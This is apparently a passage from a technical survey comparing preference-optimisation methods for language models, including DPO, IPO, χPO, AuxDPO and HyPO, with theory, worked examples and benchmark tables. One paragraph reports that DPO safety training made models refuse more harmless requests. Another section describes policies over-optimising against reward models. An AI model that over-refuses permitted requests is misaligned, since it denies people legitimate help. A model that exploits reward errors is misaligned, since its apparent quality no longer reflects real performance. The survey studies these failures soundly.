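| 0.05, 0.15, 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

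Cho and colleagues prove that if the Bounded-DPO loss falls at every step of training on a single pair, the preferred response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the probability of B can still fall from 0.3 to almost 0.15, so the method limits displacement but does not rule it out. It also does not solve the problem of unanimous labels, because if the data contain only this pair, the optimal policy always produces B, whatever $\beta$ is.

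On IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3 with Bounded-DPO, 73.5 with DPO plus an SFT term, and 72.7 with DPO. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences this small could be noise.

Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight models on safety preferences. DPO gave strong protection against harmful requests, but the models refused more harmless ones and their answers got worse. IPO avoided these side effects but improved safety only slightly. Suan came close to DPO's protection without the side effects. However, the researchers tuned Suan and left the other methods at their published default settings.

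### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation by using one reward model in place of human judges and training a second on its labels. They then optimised a policy against the second model and tracked the policy's score under the first.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern with DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC uses the loss $\max(0, 1-u)$, where $u$ is the scaled gap between log-ratios, so its gradient is zero once $u$ exceeds 1. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

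Win rates for DPO, IPO and SLiC rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With weak regularisation, many runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none. SLiC did about as badly as DPO, although SLiC, like IPO, stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses at a finite size. One possible reason is that IPO also narrows the gap when it exceeds the target, whereas SLiC does not.

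For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate. A developer therefore has to generate and judge outputs during training to know when to stop. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimisation, so a bias towards long answers in the judge or the data was not its only cause.

Changing $\beta$ is not a reliable fix. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that the quality of DPO's output collapsed at $\beta = 0.01$ on Llama 3.1, and that drift from the reference model did not change predictably with $\beta$. Yet Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO chat results on Llama 3.1 8B at $\beta = 0.003$. The safe range evidently depends on the data and the other training settings.

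### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty itself is too weak. Let $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The KL divergence averages $\log z$ over the policy's responses, so a rare response made a million times more likely contributes only about 14 each time it appears. The chi-squared divergence averages $z$ itself, up to constants, so the same response contributes about a million.

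Their method, χPO, combines the two penalties:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\beta$ weights both penalties. At the optimum, $r(x,y) = \beta(z + \log z)$ plus a constant for each prompt, whereas RLHF's optimum has $\beta \log z$. The constant cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so χPO only has to replace $\log z$ with $z + \log z$ in DPO's loss and clip extreme gaps. χPO keeps the KL term because a chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the formula for $r(x,y)$ then no longer holds.

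Suppose the reference model gives a bad response once in 10,000 samples, and an error in the estimated rewards gives that response a reward of 2 while every other response gets 0. With $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal RLHF policy produces the bad response 69% of the time, compared with 0.09% for the optimal χPO policy. χPO would also be slow to adopt the rare response if it really were excellent.

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, χPO's optimum can make a response at most $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as it was before training, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for RLHF. With $R = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are 21 and about 485 million.

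Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, the trained policy's average reward falls short of any chosen comparison policy $\pi'$ by at most about

$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}\left[\frac{\pi'(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $V$ limits the gap between two responses' scores, while $n$ and $|\Pi|$ again count the comparisons and the possible policies. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover the comparison policy. It is about 1.75 for RLHF's optimum in the three-response example (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), and 10,000 for a policy that always gives the one-in-10,000 response. χPO can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well. DPO's known guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy in $\Pi$, even if that policy is a bad one.

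The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the compared responses come from the reference model, and that $\Pi$ contains χPO's optimum. The best $\beta$ depends on $C$, and developers, who do not know $C$, get a weaker guarantee with $C$ in place of $\sqrt{C}$. Huang and colleagues also show that adding an SFT term to DPO does not give the same protection unless the set of policies is convex, an unrealistic condition for language models.

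### When the policy cannot express the reward

DPO's derivation assumes that training can set every response's probability separately, but in a language model these probabilities depend on shared parameters. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then finds the closest fit the policy can express to the true rewards, weighting each pair of responses by how many times it was compared. The result can therefore depend heavily on which pairs annotators compared.

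The counterexample has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$. Responses A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 2 as before, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to $1$, $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{-\theta}$. Raising B's probability therefore always lowers C's. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, so each response starts with a probability of one-third.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between B and A. B wins 73% of them, and with $\beta = 1$ DPO fits this result by setting $\theta = 1$. That makes C, the best response, the rarest:

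| Training | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly B against A | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| DPO, mostly C against B | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| RLHF with accurate rewards | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.42 |

The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons and an exact minimum, so the failure does not come from noisy labels, too little data or poor optimisation. RLHF with accurate rewards cannot end below the starting average, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option and incurs no KL penalty.

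Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to each response's score, so the loss for a pair becomes $-\log\sigma(u + \delta_w - \delta_l)$, where $u$ is DPO's scaled gap. A constraint on the $\delta$ values keeps them from changing the solution RLHF would reach near the reference model. In the example, the constraint allows $\delta$ to raise B and C together but not separately. The $\delta$ values can then account for B's wins over A, and $\theta$ settles at −0.5 whatever the proportions of the three pairs, which gives the policy in the third row of the table. This policy falls short of RLHF because the theory is accurate only for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference model.

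In practice, AuxDPO has two $\delta$ values for each training pair and enforces the constraint with a penalty. A language model usually has far more parameters than there are training responses, so an exact constraint would normally force every $\delta$ to zero, leaving plain DPO. The method therefore relies on enforcing the constraint loosely, which may also let $\delta$ absorb the effect of mislabelled pairs.

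Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training on UltraFeedback. After training, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. These results favour AuxDPO, but they do not show that misspecification caused DPO's lower score. The one-parameter example proves that DPO can reverse a preference, but it does not show that this happens often in large models. IPO and other offline methods share the underlying problem because they also fit the policy directly to comparisons.

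### Coverage and on-policy training

Suppose the three-response example has a fourth response, D, which is nonsense and has a reference probability of one in a million. If the data compare only A and B, a policy that gives D a probability of 0.8 can still have a perfect DPO loss. In RLHF, the policy generates responses during training, so this policy would often produce D. Each time, the log-ratio in the KL penalty would be about 13.6, so D alone would contribute about 10.9 to the divergence. DPO never generates D, so the drift would not show up in training.

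Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need broader data than RLHF. RLHF's data needs to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because its penalty can keep the policy there. But they note that a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference model can still make some rare responses far more likely, a weakness that χPO addresses. DPO can also fail when coverage is good, as in Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample, where the reference model produces all three responses equally often.

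Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, keeps DPO's loss on the recorded pairs and estimates the KL penalty from newly generated responses. These responses need no labels, so HyPO needs no reward model. In tests on summarising Reddit posts, models trained with HyPO had a higher win rate than those trained with DPO and stayed closer to the reference model.

Another option is to have the policy write new pairs and a preference model label them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that whether this helps depends on the policy. They trained three models for two rounds of DPO. In each round the pairs came either from UltraFeedback or from the policy, and the preference model PairRM labelled both. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

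| Source of pairs | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, then policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Policy, then UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Policy, then policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

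Llama 3 always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr did best when trained on UltraFeedback and then on its own responses, while Phi-2 never did better with its own responses. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak policy needs varied examples before it can find good responses by itself. On-policy data consists of the policy's own responses, so it is of limited use if few of them are good.

In one test, Zephyr was trained on responses from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Used in the first round, the Llama 3 responses raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. Used after a first round on UltraFeedback, they raised it by a further 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data.

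Sun and colleagues propose comparing the policy's responses with the dataset's and training on whichever wins more often. This test picked the better source in eight of the nine cases in the table. However, it does not measure variety, so it could not have predicted the weak first-round result from Llama 3's responses.

New data does not guarantee stability either. When the experiment was repeated with SLiC, Llama 3's win rate fell from 28.9% after a first round on UltraFeedback to 12.7% after a second round on its own responses.

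### The language-model methods side by side

The reward and preference models in this table score or label responses during training. The table excludes models that developers may have used earlier to label a dataset.

| Method | Data | Extra models | Known failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Pairs and new responses | Reference, reward | Exploits errors in the reward model | KL penalty |
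| DPO | Pairs | Reference | Displacement, over-optimisation | Early stopping, removal of very similar pairs |
| IPO | Pairs | Reference | Displacement | Finite target gap |
| Bounded-DPO | Pairs | Reference | Collapse onto a response that always wins | Limit on the rejected response's influence |
| χPO | Pairs | Reference | Slow to adopt rare good responses | Penalty on the probability ratio |
| AuxDPO | Pairs | Reference | May absorb more than misspecification | Constraint on the added variables |
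| KTO | Single labels | Reference | Ignores hard examples | Lower β, more passes through the data |
| NCA | Pairs or rated responses | Reference | No lower limit on rejected responses | Loss rises if the preferred response becomes less likely |
| APO | Pairs | Reference | Imitates responses worse than the policy's own | Choice of APO-zero or APO-down |
| ORPO | Pairs | None | Weaker results when trained in one stage | Separate SFT stage |
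| SimPO | Pairs | None | Loses maths ability at high learning rates | Low learning rate |
| VAR | Responses with rewards | Reference, reward | Imitates a bad response if it is the only one | Several responses per prompt |
| PMPO | Good labels, bad labels or both | Reference | Unlimited push against bad responses if β is too low | β above the threshold |
| Preference distillation | Pairs, usually with new responses | Reference, reward | Copies the reward model's errors | Regularised reward model |
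| Nash-MD | New responses | Reference, preference | Slow convergence | Mixing with the reference model |
| SPPO | New responses | Previous policy, preference | Policies may circle the equilibrium | Few rounds, checks on each policy |
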